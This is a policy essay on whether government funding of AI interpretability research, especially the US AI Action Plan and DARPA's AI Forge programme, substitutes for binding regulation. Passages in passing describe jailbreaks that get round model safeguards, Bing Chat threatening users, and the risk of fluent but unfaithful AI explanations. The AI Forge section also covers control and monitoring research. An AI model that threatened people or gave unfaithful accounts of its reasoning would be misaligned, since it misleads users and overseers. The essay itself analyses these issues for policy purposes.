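# Interpretability research funding as a substitute for binding AI regulation

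## The argument and how to test it

Interpretability is research that explains an AI model's behaviour, chiefly by studying the computations inside it. It is needed because developers make a large language model by training, which adjusts billions of numbers inside a neural network until its outputs are useful. The resulting system works, but no one can read it the way a programmer can read an accounting program and point to the line that works out the tax. Interpretability researchers try to work back from those numbers to the reasons for a given answer.

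A binding requirement is a legal duty on developers or users of AI, backed by a penalty or by the power to stop the activity. A duty to report serious accidents to a regulator would count, and so would a ban on selling any model that fails a specified test. A company's own safety policy does not count, because the company can rewrite it.

The United States, Britain and Canada have all, in some form, funded interpretability research while resisting or postponing binding rules. They are growth-first governments, meaning their stated AI policy ranks adoption, investment and competitiveness above new restrictions. Critics say the research is taking the place of rules. Supporters reply that it has to come before rules, or that it will make some of them unnecessary.

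### Why growth-first governments like the research

The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a policy memo addressed to the US government, shows why funding interpretability research is attractive. It argues that opacity holds back adoption, citing a 2021 warning from the National Security Commission on AI, a bipartisan American body, that leaders would not adopt, and Congress would not fund, systems that behaved unpredictably. The memo likens interpretability to an MRI scan, which gives an observer an understandable picture of hidden processes. According to the memo, engineers with such a picture could correct a model's outdated facts without damaging the rest of it, and make it forget secrets that it memorised in training. They might also learn to block jailbreaks, the prompts that users craft to get round a model's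 safeguards. The memo's examples come largely from the work of diplomats, intelligence agencies and armed forces, which have the most to lose from such failures.

According to the memo, AI companies expect to need 5 to 10 years to reliably understand what happens inside their models. If very capable systems arrive sooner, policymakers will have to choose between deploying systems that nobody understands and slowing down while rivals go ahead. Faster research could let them avoid that choice.

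The memo's author recommends that Washington fund interpretability through grants, prizes, tax credits and guaranteed purchases. Federal agencies would sign research agreements with AI companies and interpretability groups, attack AI systems meant for high-stakes use, and repair the weaknesses they found. Government buyers would favour the more interpretable product. None of these measures would restrict what a developer may build or sell. The author comes closest to proposing a duty when he or she remarks that requiring companies to disclose how they use interpretability before a release "could be helpful", mainly as a way to rank companies' efforts.

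This suits a government that wants growth, and the US AI Action Plan of 2025 includes interpretability research on similar grounds. A government wins support from the people it gives grants to, whereas a rule angers those who must obey it and may go unnoticed by those it protects. Still, the memo contains no argument against regulation, and its author says that interpretability is only one part of a safety strategy. The appeal of funding research instead of making rules is a reason to suspect substitution, but it does not show that any rule has been lost.

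### Three claims that need different evidence

The complaint that research "replaces" regulation runs together claims about motive and claims about effect. They can come apart.

The motive claim is that governments or companies fund research to avoid rules. Establishing it requires evidence of what the funders wanted, from internal papers or the testimony of people who were present. Such evidence is rare, and tobacco is the famous exception. In 1954, four years after a medical journal confirmed the link between smoking and lung cancer, the heads of the largest American cigarette companies and the public relations executive John W. Hill founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill persuaded them that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it, because funded research could amplify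 the sceptics.

Outsiders know about this because whistleblowers and lawsuits made the companies' papers public, as *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* recounts. The first study based on those papers appeared in 1995, about four decades after the committee was founded. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* uses a later find, a 1989 planning document from a British-based company, to show that tobacco companies knew their voluntary agreements did not work and promoted them partly to head off mandatory regulation. The companies' youth smoking prevention programmes, typically run in partnership with governments, had the same purpose. A 1998 legal settlement dissolved the research committee's successor and two other industry bodies.

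A less famous episode is the closer parallel to publicly funded AI research. Around 1970, the US National Cancer Institute was trying to develop a less hazardous cigarette and invited tobacco company representatives on to the planning committee. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, a history based on internal documents, reports that the institute's officials assumed manufacturers wanted safer cigarettes and thought the companies had expertise the institute lacked. The research was publicly funded and aimed at a technical fix, and the companies that regulation would have bound helped to plan it. But the officials' recorded motive was hope for a safer cigarette, so a government can run a research programme that suits an industry without intending to protect it from regulation.

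The substitution claim is that funding research makes binding requirements less likely or delays them. This is hard to test because a government that dislikes rules may fund research and pass no rules, but it might have passed none without the research too. Evidence for the claim therefore has to include a rule that had some chance of passing, such as a bill with votes behind it that legislators dropped, citing the research programme as the reason. It also helps to compare similar countries or similar hazards where one had the programme and the other did not.

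The precursor claim is that funded research produces the measurements and expertise that later rules build on. It is the easiest of the three claims to check because rulemaking is documented. If the claim holds in a given case, the later rule will contain a test method, limit or definition that came from the research programme, or the agency enforcing the rule will employ people the programme trained.

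A single research programme can delay a rule for ten years and then supply the numbers in it, so both claims about effect can be true. The funder's motive doesn't settle the matter either, since research funded in bad faith may still find something.

### The case for research first

In September 2024, seventeen academics published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024), a short statement on how governments should handle uncertainty about AI. California's legislature had just passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most powerful models to write and follow safety plans, and Governor Gavin Newsom was about to veto it. The academics argued that "highly committal" measures should require strong evidence of the risks, since a major law aimed at a danger nobody understands may do more harm than good. They asked researchers to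 measure marginal risk, the extra danger that an AI model adds to what people can already do with existing tools such as search engines. For example, if a chatbot gives a would-be poisoner only the information a library would, regulating chatbots would do little to prevent poisonings.

For example, they saw "no solid evidence" for the thresholds in the European Union's AI Act and an American executive order then in force, both of which singled out models by the amount of computation used to train them. The fear is that an early rule will lock in the wrong test. Companies would then spend their effort on passing it, and legislators would be slow to change it. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have made the same point. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) quotes a 2024 letter in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued against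 legislating "too prescriptively, too early" because evaluation science was still young. OpenAI had told the US government in 2023 that its efforts should go towards maturing the science.

The fear is reasonable, and some of the best evidence for it comes from the critics' side. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites a systematic review of harmlessness benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to score a model's safety. Many of these tests turned out to track a model's general capability. A law with those tests written into it would have rewarded companies for building more capable models.

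Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, took the argument further in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (Casado, 2024). He wrote that the United States should depart from its existing rules only once it understands AI's marginal risks. He argued that laws on computer systems already cover AI and that decades of experience have improved them. He also recalled predictions that the language model GPT-2 was too dangerous to release and that faked videos would swing the 2024 presidential election. Little had come of either prediction by that December. Casado set a much higher bar for "marginal risk" than the academics had. They used the term for any added danger, while he reserved it for a new class of risk that requires a wholesale shift in policy, as internet worms once did.

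Neither the essay nor the academics' statement specifies how much evidence would be enough. The academics came closer by asking for a blueprint that matches possible future conditions, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, to policy responses agreed in advance. The newsletter Transformer noted that this closely resembles the "if-then" commitments AI companies had begun to adopt, under which a model that reaches a dangerous capability may go no further until certain safeguards are in place. Written into law, such a commitment becomes a trigger, meaning a date, finding or event that obliges officials to decide on a rule. Transformer's writer thought it too early to set particular triggers in law and preferred to make companies write their own and stick to them. But the piece ends with a useful test of good faith. It argues that people who want evidence before regulation should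 be willing to name that evidence, and if they refuse, it is fair to wonder whether they want any regulation at all. People rarely write down their motives, so this may be the best sign of them an observer can get.

### The case against waiting

Casper and his co-authors, all academic AI researchers, do not dispute that policy needs evidence. They object that the evidence legislators are told to wait for is biased, and that waiting will not correct the bias. In 2024, Casper had also criticised some of the claims made for interpretability.

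One problem is that companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening its users in February 2023, the company patched it and never published a report on what went wrong. Another is that some harms are easier to measure than others. A tester can quickly catch a model making an openly hostile remark about an ethnic group, but the subtler associations that remain in the model take far more work to find. Past safety is also a poor guide to rare disasters. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it exploded in 1986, and those successes made it easier for engineers to neglect warnings.

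Large technology companies also publish AI research and have funded or employed many academics in the field. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta all ranked among the twenty largest contributors of papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites a 2020 study of a handful of prestigious universities, which found that 88 percent of AI faculty had at some point taken money or a job from a large technology company.

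Casper and colleagues turned this charge on the seventeen academics. They wrote that five had undisclosed ties to companies that AI rules might affect: a vice president at Meta, and founders of World Labs, Together.ai, Databricks, Anyscale and :probabl. A note added to the statement in October 2024 said that several authors had unlisted affiliations and had written in a personal capacity, but it did not name the affiliations. A longer version of the argument, published in July 2025, listed company posts, including Fei-Fei Li's at World Labs and Ion Stoica's at Databricks and Anyscale.

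The conflict of interest matters here because of how others used the statement, though it does not make the argument wrong. According to Fortune (2024), Casado told a conference that a venture capitalist is plainly biased and should not drive the conversation, and that he hoped academics and technologists would inform policymakers. His essay a few days later relied on "a highly respected collection of organized experts". If those experts hold stakes in the same industry, their agreement with an investor is weaker evidence than it seems.

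In an interview that accompanied the longer version, Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), lead author Rishi Bommasani conceded that calls for evidence have been used to block governance. He wanted policy to speed up the supply of evidence so that a lack of it would not paralyse legislators.

The critics' most useful idea is to distinguish substantive rules from process rules. A substantive rule requires a product to meet a set limit or stay off the market. A process rule requires a company to document, test, report or give access, but sets no limit on the technology itself. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print a nutrition label is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. But they think it is a reason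 to adopt process rules, because these rules produce the missing evidence. For example, companies can report accidents without a theory of what happens inside a model, and their reports create a record of those accidents.

They set out 15 objectives, all of which they class as process:

- a public institute to study AI risks;
- registration of advanced models with the government;
- documents on each model's purpose and scale, internal and outside risk assessments, plans to reduce risk, monitoring after release, security, computing power and shutdown procedures;
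- publication of those documents with sensitive parts removed, and power for courts to compare one company's papers with another's;
- labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers and reports of serious incidents.

Lawyers routinely advise companies not to write down hazards, because plaintiffs could use the records in court. This strengthens the argument for making documentation compulsory, since a prudent firm will otherwise produce less evidence of danger than it could. The same incentive presumably applies to interpretability, because a developer that finds something alarming inside its model creates a record that could be used against it.

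Casper and colleagues scored seven jurisdictions against their list in February 2025. Britain and Canada each met one of the fifteen objectives, the research institute. The United States also had an institute, along with partial proposals for registration and for reporting on computing power. The European Union met nine objectives in full and five in part. The scores match the pattern that the substitution claim predicts, but they cannot show that the institutes kept the other fourteen measures from passing. They also date from before much of the policy now in dispute.

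Opponents say that 15 new duties would burden developers and gradually lead to heavier regulation. The critics answer that large developers have already promised to do much of this voluntarily, and that a legislature that goes further because of what the documents show will have acted on evidence. The second reply seems right, but the first is weaker than it sounds, because a duty that a court enforces burdens a company more than a promise it can interpret for itself, and small firms have made no such promises. Casper and colleagues call the cost of some unneeded paperwork "practically negligible" beside the risks, but they don't estimate it.

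Their paper also draws an analogy with tobacco, which needs care because cigarette makers paid for research to deny a harm that their own scientists had recognised, whereas interpretability researchers are looking for faults. Several AI executives also talk about the dangers of their products more than their critics do. Hiscott concedes this difference, then suggests a cynical reading: executives who stress how hard the problem is make themselves the natural people to solve it, and so gain influence over their own oversight. Yew and Judge describe how that can work without anyone faking a result. Companies present their safety evaluations as rigorous enough to support voluntary commitments but too immature to support law. Both descriptions lead to more research but not to a requirement. Yew and Judge add that the techniques may still protect people. They write mostly about evaluation, so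 extending their point to interpretability requires a small further inference.

### Who brings evidence to regulators

If companies were using research to dominate the argument over rules, one might expect their submissions to regulators to cite it heavily. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. They collected 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 American federal proposals and requests for information about AI, used language models to extract every source cited, and compared groups of commenters, holding comment length constant.

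Businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation. Universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many, and only private individuals cited fewer. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites. About half of the comments from businesses cited the company's own work, but self-citation was common in every group. More than half of all self-citations came from 38 commenters, including 13 civil society organisations and 10 businesses.

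This finding counts against the simplest version of the capture argument, in which industry overwhelms officials with technical papers. Tran and colleagues point out that it also fits poorly with industry's calls for evidence-based policy. But citation counts don't measure the quality or effect of the citations, and the study could not test whether any comment changed a rule. Companies can also reach officials in other ways, including lobbying and testimony to Congress. Trade associations, which often speak for the same firms, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate businesses did, so they may be making part of the industry's case.

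### A worked example

The disagreement is smaller than the rhetoric suggests when framed as a choice under uncertainty. The illustrative figures below were chosen for easy arithmetic and do not describe any actual AI risk.

Suppose a suspected risk is real with probability 0.4. If it is real, a rule prevents harm worth 10 a year. The rule costs 3 a year either way. The legislature looks ahead 10 years, and research will show whether the risk is real after 3 years.

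A permanent rule adopted now prevents an expected 4 a year and costs 3, for a gain of 1 a year, or 10 over the decade. If the legislature waits, it gains nothing for three years. After that, a justified rule is worth 7 a year for seven years, or 49 in total, and the rule has a 0.4 chance of turning out to be justified. The expected gain from waiting is therefore 19.6 if the legislature always acts on the finding, and 9.8 if it acts half the time.

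The remaining option is to adopt the rule now and also do the research. The first three years yield 3, and the later years yield the same 19.6, provided that the legislature repeals the rule if the risk proves unreal. If it never repeals the rule, there is a 0.6 chance of losing 3 a year for seven years for no benefit. That reduces the total by 12.6, from 22.6 back to 10, and the research is wasted.

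| Policy | What the legislature does after the research | Expected net gain |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent rule now | Nothing | 10 |
| Wait for research | Always adopts a justified rule | 19.6 |
| Wait for research | Adopts a justified rule half the time | 9.8 |
| Rule now, plus research | Always repeals an unneeded rule | 22.6 |
| Rule now, plus research | Never repeals an unneeded rule | 10 |

So the dispute depends on how long research takes, how often rules follow it, and how often legislatures repeal bad rules. With these figures, waiting is better than a permanent rule only if justified rules follow the research more than about 51 percent of the time. Even if they always do, waiting is worse if the research takes longer than about six and a half years. Transformer's writer supposed that a law might take 24 months after a warning sign appeared, and a two-year delay would lower waiting's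 best result from 19.6 to 14. A trigger enacted beforehand would avoid most of that loss. But a legislature that is sure to act on research should still prefer to wait unless it would repeal unneeded rules at least 76 percent of the time.

The starting probability also matters, and here the advocates of a high evidentiary standard have a point. The early rule produces a net benefit while the research continues if that probability is 0.4, but not if it is below 0.3. At 0.2, waiting for research yields 9.8 if a justified rule always follows, while an early rule with certain repeal yields 6.8.

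The same calculation can include the critics' argument for process rules. If compulsory documents shortened the research from three years to two, waiting would gain another 2.8, again assuming that justified rules always follow. The documents would be worth requiring if their total cost were less than 2.8.

The example leaves out irreversible harm. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model this problem by distinguishing learning by doing, in which people discover a technology's effects by scaling it up, from learning by waiting, in which they learn over time while its scale stays fixed. In their model, scaling up is irreversible and waiting delays the benefits. They prove that the best guaranteed result, whatever the company privately learns, comes from a cap on how far it may scale in each period, which the regulator adjusts as information arrives. The guarantee holds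 for a wide range of company preferences, including indifference to some of the harm done to others.

Koh and Sanguanmoo define waiting more strictly than people usually do in politics. A government that funds research while companies keep deploying new models is not waiting in their sense, because the technology's scale keeps growing. It is learning by doing while also funding research. A weakness of their result is that it assumes a regulator who wants what is best for society and raises or lowers the cap whenever the evidence calls for it. Real legislatures may do neither, and how often they act on research or repeal a mistaken rule has to be checked against the historical record.

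## The US AI Action Plan and the AI Forge programme

In July 2025 the Trump administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, a list of instructions to federal agencies. The plan directs them to fund interpretability research and remove regulation, so it contains both halves of the substitution claim. AI Forge, the research programme that followed, is too new to have results, but its design, sponsors and pace already offer some evidence of whether it could replace rules or prepare for them.

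### Research and deregulation in one plan

The plan's text, which appears in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws and policies, begins with regulation. Its authors write that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", whether the bureaucracy is state or federal. They count President Trump's repeal of a Biden-era executive order on AI as progress already made. Five instructions follow:

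- The White House science office asks businesses and the public which federal regulations hold AI back.
- The budget office works with all agencies to revise or repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI.
- Agencies with discretionary AI money consider a state's AI rules before making awards, and limit funding where those rules might make it less effective.
- The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecoms and broadcasting, checks whether state AI rules obstruct its work.
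- Officials review investigations that the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, began under President Biden, and seek changes to past orders that unduly burden AI innovation.

The AI Action Plan also says that the federal government should not interfere with states' rights to pass "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation, but it does not explain which laws would qualify.

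The Action Plan discusses interpretability later, in a short passage about research breakthroughs. It warns that opaque models are hard to predict, and so hard to use in defence or anywhere else that lives are at stake. It recommends three actions. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the American military, should start a programme on interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. A forthcoming national research plan should prioritise the same subjects. Agencies should organise a hackathon in which academics probe AI systems for security holes and test how transparent they are.

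The stated purpose is to let the government use AI in more places, above all in national security, and does not include protecting the public from commercial AI. The plan does not cite the promise of research as a reason to cut red tape, and its case for research does not mention rules that the research might make unnecessary. Because the two passages do not refer to each other, the administration could have dropped either one without changing the other.

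The AI Action Plan makes a claim similar to the precursor claim, but about evaluations, the tests that developers and others use to measure a model's performance. It says that rigorous evaluations can help to define and measure reliability in regulated industries, and that regulators should, over time, explore using them when applying existing law. For example, a medical regulator might judge a diagnostic model under an old safety law by its scores on a new test. The plan also attributes the slow uptake of AI partly to a lack of clear standards for governance and reducing risk, and calls for national standards in fields such as healthcare, energy and agriculture. The administration therefore accepted measurement and even standards but opposed new duties, and the plan does not oblige any company to meet the standards it calls for.

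### The December 2025 order on state laws

Five months later, on 11 December 2025, the administration went further against the states when Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order's stated policy is to sustain American dominance in AI through a "minimally burdensome" national framework. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Ensuring a National Policy Framework*, a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, lists four kinds of action in the order: identifying onerous state AI laws, challenging them in court, restricting funds to states that keep them, and moving towards preemption, in which federal law overrides state law.

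The order gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, according to National Law Review's *White House Issues Executive Order Seeking a National AI Policy Framework* (2025). The money at stake includes grants from a federal programme that extends broadband access, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. The order also told officials to look for state laws that require ideological bias or make a model alter truthful answers.

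The order directs officials to draft a recommendation to Congress on preemption. Another law firm, Moore & Van Allen, lists what the draft must leave to the states: child safety, most data centre and computing infrastructure matters, the states' own purchase and use of AI, and other topics to be decided later. A state law requiring a frontier developer to publish a safety plan falls under none of the named exceptions.

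A court can strike down a state law and Congress can override one, but an executive order can do neither. Until a court or Congress acts, a state can keep its law at the risk of losing a grant. The order therefore works mainly by making state laws more expensive to pass and defend. It is also much harsher than the July plan, which proposed only to withhold money and made an allowance for prudent laws.

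The December 2025 order matters to the substitution claim because of its date. State AI laws are the kind of binding rule that the claim says interpretability funding replaces. Legislatures had passed them without waiting for interpretability research, and several were already in force. The administration set out to remove them a month before AI Forge held its first workshop, so it is very unlikely to have relied on the programme's research, which did not yet exist. A later official could still cite AI Forge as a reason to hold off on regulation, and that would be evidence for the claim.

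### How AI Forge works

DARPA runs AI Forge with the National Science Foundation (NSF), a large funder of university research, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing and standards office, which was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. The programme began with a January 2026 workshop attended by eight frontier AI companies, chief AI officers from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies, and other officials. According to DARPA's resulting June 2026 report, *AI Forge*, the attendees agreed on the problems that researchers should solve. DARPA also consulted the people who wrote the Action Plan. Its account of the workshop mentions no university researchers, although they are to do the work, and no one else from outside government and industry.

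The report lists 15 challenges, five each in interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. DARPA published it with a request for information, which asked universities to describe by 22 June what they could contribute. The request did not yet offer funding. NSF said the replies would go into a repository of interested universities. Nearly 130 arrived, according to DARPA's *AI Forge* web page.

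GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a page by the company that operates the programme's website, describes how teams win grants. Riverside Research, which administers the programme, sends a call for proposals to member universities. Each university may submit one five-page abstract on one challenge. A Governing Council invites the most promising teams to present at a Pitch Day and then chooses the winners. Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each winning team, which works for 12 months and then demonstrates its results to the council. A new call should follow about every six months, and losing teams may apply again.

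One term of that process is that teams should release what they make under a permissive open-source licence, which lets anyone use and modify it. A civilian regulator, a rival company or a consumer group could then use a tool that DARPA paid for without asking permission.

### The interpretability challenges

DARPA wants explanations that somebody on duty can act on, which it calls operational interpretability. The hypothetical examples below show what each challenge involves.

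"Scaling Causal Interpretability for Predictive Diagnostics" is the closest to what most researchers mean by interpretability. If a model that reads satellite images labels a lorry as a missile launcher, a researcher might notice that a certain pattern of activity inside the network accompanies that label. This is only a correlation. To show that the pattern causes the label, the researcher has to alter only the pattern and see whether the label changes. DARPA thinks academics have laid the foundations for such causal work but that the methods remain fragile. It wants them robust enough for an operator to predict how a mechanism will behave under stress and how the model's logic shifts during use. The same tools might also extract new scientific ideas from models trained on scientific data.

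The challenge on "Black-Box Analysis of Long-Horizon Failures" deals with faults that build up slowly in systems whose internals the investigator cannot see. An AI system that orders spare parts might misread a delivery note and ground an aircraft days later, after hundreds of steps that each looked sensible. DARPA wants tools that monitor behaviour continuously, detect failures and keep verifiable records, so that investigators can find the root cause and assign responsibility. Of the five challenges, this one might be the most useful to a civilian authority, because an accident investigator could use such tools without the developer's permission to look inside the model. It also shows that some of this research is close to regulation. Casper and colleagues want to oblige companies to report serious incidents, and DARPA is funding research into what a good incident record would contain.

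Interpretability currently depends on specialists who analyse one behaviour at a time. "Automated Interpretability at Scale" calls for software that would automatically produce explanations from text, images, sound or other sensor data and tailor them to the reader's job, since a pilot and a maintenance engineer need to know different things about the same fault. DARPA recognises that the software could write fluent explanations that have little to do with the model's actual reasons, and that people could trust them. The challenge therefore includes continuous checking of the explanations. A civilian law that gave people a right to an explanation would need the same check, because otherwise a company could comply by generating plausible explanations, whether or not they were accurate.

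AI agents need a separate challenge because they do more than answer questions. They pursue a goal through a series of actions, such as searching files, running programs and sending messages. To explain why an agent took those actions, an investigator has to reconstruct how it set goals, made plans, chose tools and changed its memory. DARPA suggests looking for behavioural "fingerprints" of common failures and tracing odd behaviour back to the part of the training that produced it.

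The last of the five concerns how people can evaluate AI systems for scientific discovery that know more than they do. A competent person can check a program by running it, but a hypothesis in biology may take years to test. DARPA wants better ways to combine expert opinion with the assessments of AI judges, and to test those judges. The end product would be an "evidence package" that flags errors and gives other scientists enough information to check the result. The problem is important, but it hardly counts as interpretability.

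DARPA seems to have come to the same view. It had promised to revise the challenges every six months, and by late November 2026 a second version had appeared in GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*. This version has nine challenges in four areas and moves the evaluation of scientific AI to a new area, AI assurance. Interpretability keeps two challenges, predicting failures as they emerge and establishing their causes.

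The cut from five challenges to two may not reduce interpretability research, because the new headings are broad enough to include causal methods, slow failures and agents. But the emphasis has shifted to whether people can detect a failure early enough to act, find its cause and correct it. That is closer to a warning light than to the MRI scan described in the Federation of American Scientists' memo. The change might help a future regulator, since a detector's error rate can be measured. The frequent revisions keep the research up to date, but they make it harder to write a standard, which needs a test that stays the same long enough to compare products.

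### Money and progress

In *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* (2026), a letter to universities, DARPA programme manager Matthew Marge wrote that each project would be worth $750,000 to $3 million or more and last up to a year. DARPA told universities to expect several awards. GovSignals reports that teams in the first round could request up to $1.5 million, including labour and overheads, with cloud computing budgeted separately.

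The programme's public pages list no total budget and no winners. In August 2026 its website listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results. According to the page for the second version of the challenges, the next schedule was due on 23 October, and GovSignals still carried that notice in late November.

If the council had funded one project at the $1.5 million cap for each of the original 15 challenges, the round would have cost $22.5 million, including $7.5 million for interpretability. These are guesses at the size of a full round, and the real figures could be much higher or lower. Still, a single round of this kind would be small by the standards of the AI industry.

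One complaint about the Action Plan was that it gave agencies research tasks without the money or staff to carry them out. This is true of its passage on interpretability, which gives no sum and creates no posts. Meanwhile, the administration was proposing deep cuts to the budgets of science agencies, including NSF. AI Forge partly answers the complaint, because it has a manager, an administrator and a stated price for each project. But DARPA did not ask universities what they could do until eleven months after the plan was published, and two months later it had no project under way.

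A year passed before any of this work could begin. That delay weakens the case for postponing rules until the science matures more than it weakens the case for funding research, because postponement relies on the science arriving. The projects are also short. An AI Forge team must compete again after 12 months, a fraction of the time that AI companies expect to need to understand their models. That may suit a team building a monitoring tool, but it is an awkward way to pay for fundamental science.

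### Whom the results are for

GovSignals lists thirteen government sponsors. Eleven belong to the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, including the Navy and Cyber Command, and the other two are NSF and CAISI. None of the thirteen regulates medicines, vehicles, banks or consumer products.

This counts against the precursor claim, at least in its civilian form. Research leads to rules most easily when regulators help choose the research questions or later hire the researchers. Here the future users are commanders and military certifiers. Non-academic federal agencies and national laboratories are not allowed to join the research teams. Graduate students are, and some could later work for a regulator, but only by chance.

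DARPA does have a kind of rule in mind. Its report opens by noting that national security systems must meet rigorous certification standards. One of its challenges in adversarial robustness is to develop tests credible enough to support "high-stakes certification and deployment decisions", so that the officials who authorise a system can defend their choice. If the tests work, the military could refuse to field an AI system that fails them. But this would bind the military as a buyer, and the report places no duty on commercial developers. A company could still sell hospitals and banks a model that nobody can explain.

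DARPA measures its success by adoption. It and NSF describe the programme as testing the hypothesis that shared research in these areas can speed up the use of AI by industry and federal agencies. By that measure, AI Forge would succeed if the Army bought more AI, but not if it produced tools that worked well and went unused.

DARPA also tells companies that by taking part they can gain credibility in national security, draw on university talent and "help shape the verification infrastructure" for the next generation of AI. Somebody worried about capture will find the last of these uncomfortable, and it recalls the cigarette makers on the National Cancer Institute's planning committee. The comparison is limited, because a military buyer has strong reasons to find faults in what it buys and DARPA can't do the work without the companies' models and computers. Even so, eight developers helped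 choose the questions, and the only outsiders present were their prospective customers.

### Could military tests spread?

Even without a civilian law, the tests could reach civilian products through government procurement. A developer that wants a defence contract has to pass the buyer's tests. If it sells much the same model to everyone, its other customers get the tested model too.

Whether this happens depends on costs. Suppose, using invented figures, that a defence contract would earn a developer $100 million, adapting its main model to pass a military test would cost $30 million, and building a separate military version would cost $50 million. The developer would do best to adapt the main model, and every customer would benefit. If the separate version cost only $10 million, the developer would build that instead, and civilian users would not benefit. If both options cost more than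 $100 million, it would turn down the contract. The result therefore depends on how different a military model has to be, and AI Forge exists because DARPA believes the military's needs differ from the market's.

There is evidence that federal buyers' standards can spread to private bodies that want federal money. Universities that win AI Forge funding must meet the government's basic rules for safeguarding contract information, and GovSignals advertises its approval under a federal security scheme for cloud services. The administration is also willing to use its purchasing power to influence AI companies. Under the Action Plan, the government is to contract only with developers of large language models who keep their systems "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". The plan's passage on interpretability has no similar clause requiring developers to be able to explain a model's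 failures, although one would be easy to write.

A purchasing condition is weaker than a binding requirement because a company can avoid it by not selling to the government. It may also test for the wrong thing. An officer needs to know whether a targeting system will still work when an enemy tries to fool it, but testing for that does very little to explain to a bank's customers why a model refused them a loan. Procurement could usefully spread tools and record-keeping habits through the industry, although defence agencies would still choose what to test.

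### Reactions, and the question of motive

AI Forge has some support among people who worry about AI. Those who shared Marge's letter on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, called its groundwork a crucial step towards getting alignment research (which tries to make AI systems do what their operators intend) into government and military use. They welcome the conversation it opens between officials, companies and academics, and do not present it as an alternative to law. The nearly 130 replies from universities, which DARPA takes as proof of urgent national demand, are better evidence that universities want research funding.

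Critics of the administration object to its wider policy but have little reason to object to the research itself, and their complaint about money and staff amounts to asking for more of it. By the standard that Casper and colleagues proposed, the Action Plan's mistake would be to treat process rules as red tape. Researchers working on DARPA's challenge on slow failures, for example, need records of accidents, but AI Forge does not require commercial developers to provide any.

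No official argues in the Action Plan's interpretability passage, DARPA's report or NSF's announcement that research should replace regulation or has to come before it. In the NSF announcement, Marge talks about combining the companies' scale with the universities' depth, and Erwin Gianchandani, a senior NSF official, talks about advancing AI capabilities for national security. Neither mentions regulation. The plan's remark about smothering AI "at this early stage" comes closest, but it refers to the youth of the industry, not to what scientists can see inside a model.

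The inference that AI Forge was meant as political cover therefore rests on the administration backing the programme while opposing state AI laws, and it is not very strong. A government that wanted reliable weapons and intelligence software would have designed a similar programme and chosen much the same sponsors. The administration opposed state AI laws before the programme existed and would probably have opposed them without it. It would probably also have publicised the programme more if it had wanted political cover.

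### The administration's position in late 2026

The voluntary accord that Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026 looks more like a substitute for rules than AI Forge does. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) adds that the audits are to be independent, that the accord is "morally binding" and that it leaves scope for federal legislation later. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

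The accord calls for audits and monitoring, as process rules do, but it is not such a rule because it sets no penalty for a company that breaks its word. This makes it fit the substitution claim better than a research programme does, since a legislator who is asked to require audits can now be told that the companies have already promised them. The accord also weakens the argument that oversight must wait for interpretability. Six companies agreed to independent audits while their models were still largely opaque, so they must have thought that auditors could find something useful to inspect.

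In the same week, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The order defines the new term using the existing legal definition of AI, so it does not change what any statute covers. Giella also reports that a Super Intelligence Task Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, has issued guidance on compliance. On 4 December, Trump said that the technology "might be too super" at times and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

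CAISI, which is housed at the standards institute NIST, has become CAISSI. According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its duties are to help industry write voluntary standards, make voluntary testing agreements with developers and concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It must also guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which makes it unlikely to write binding rules at home.

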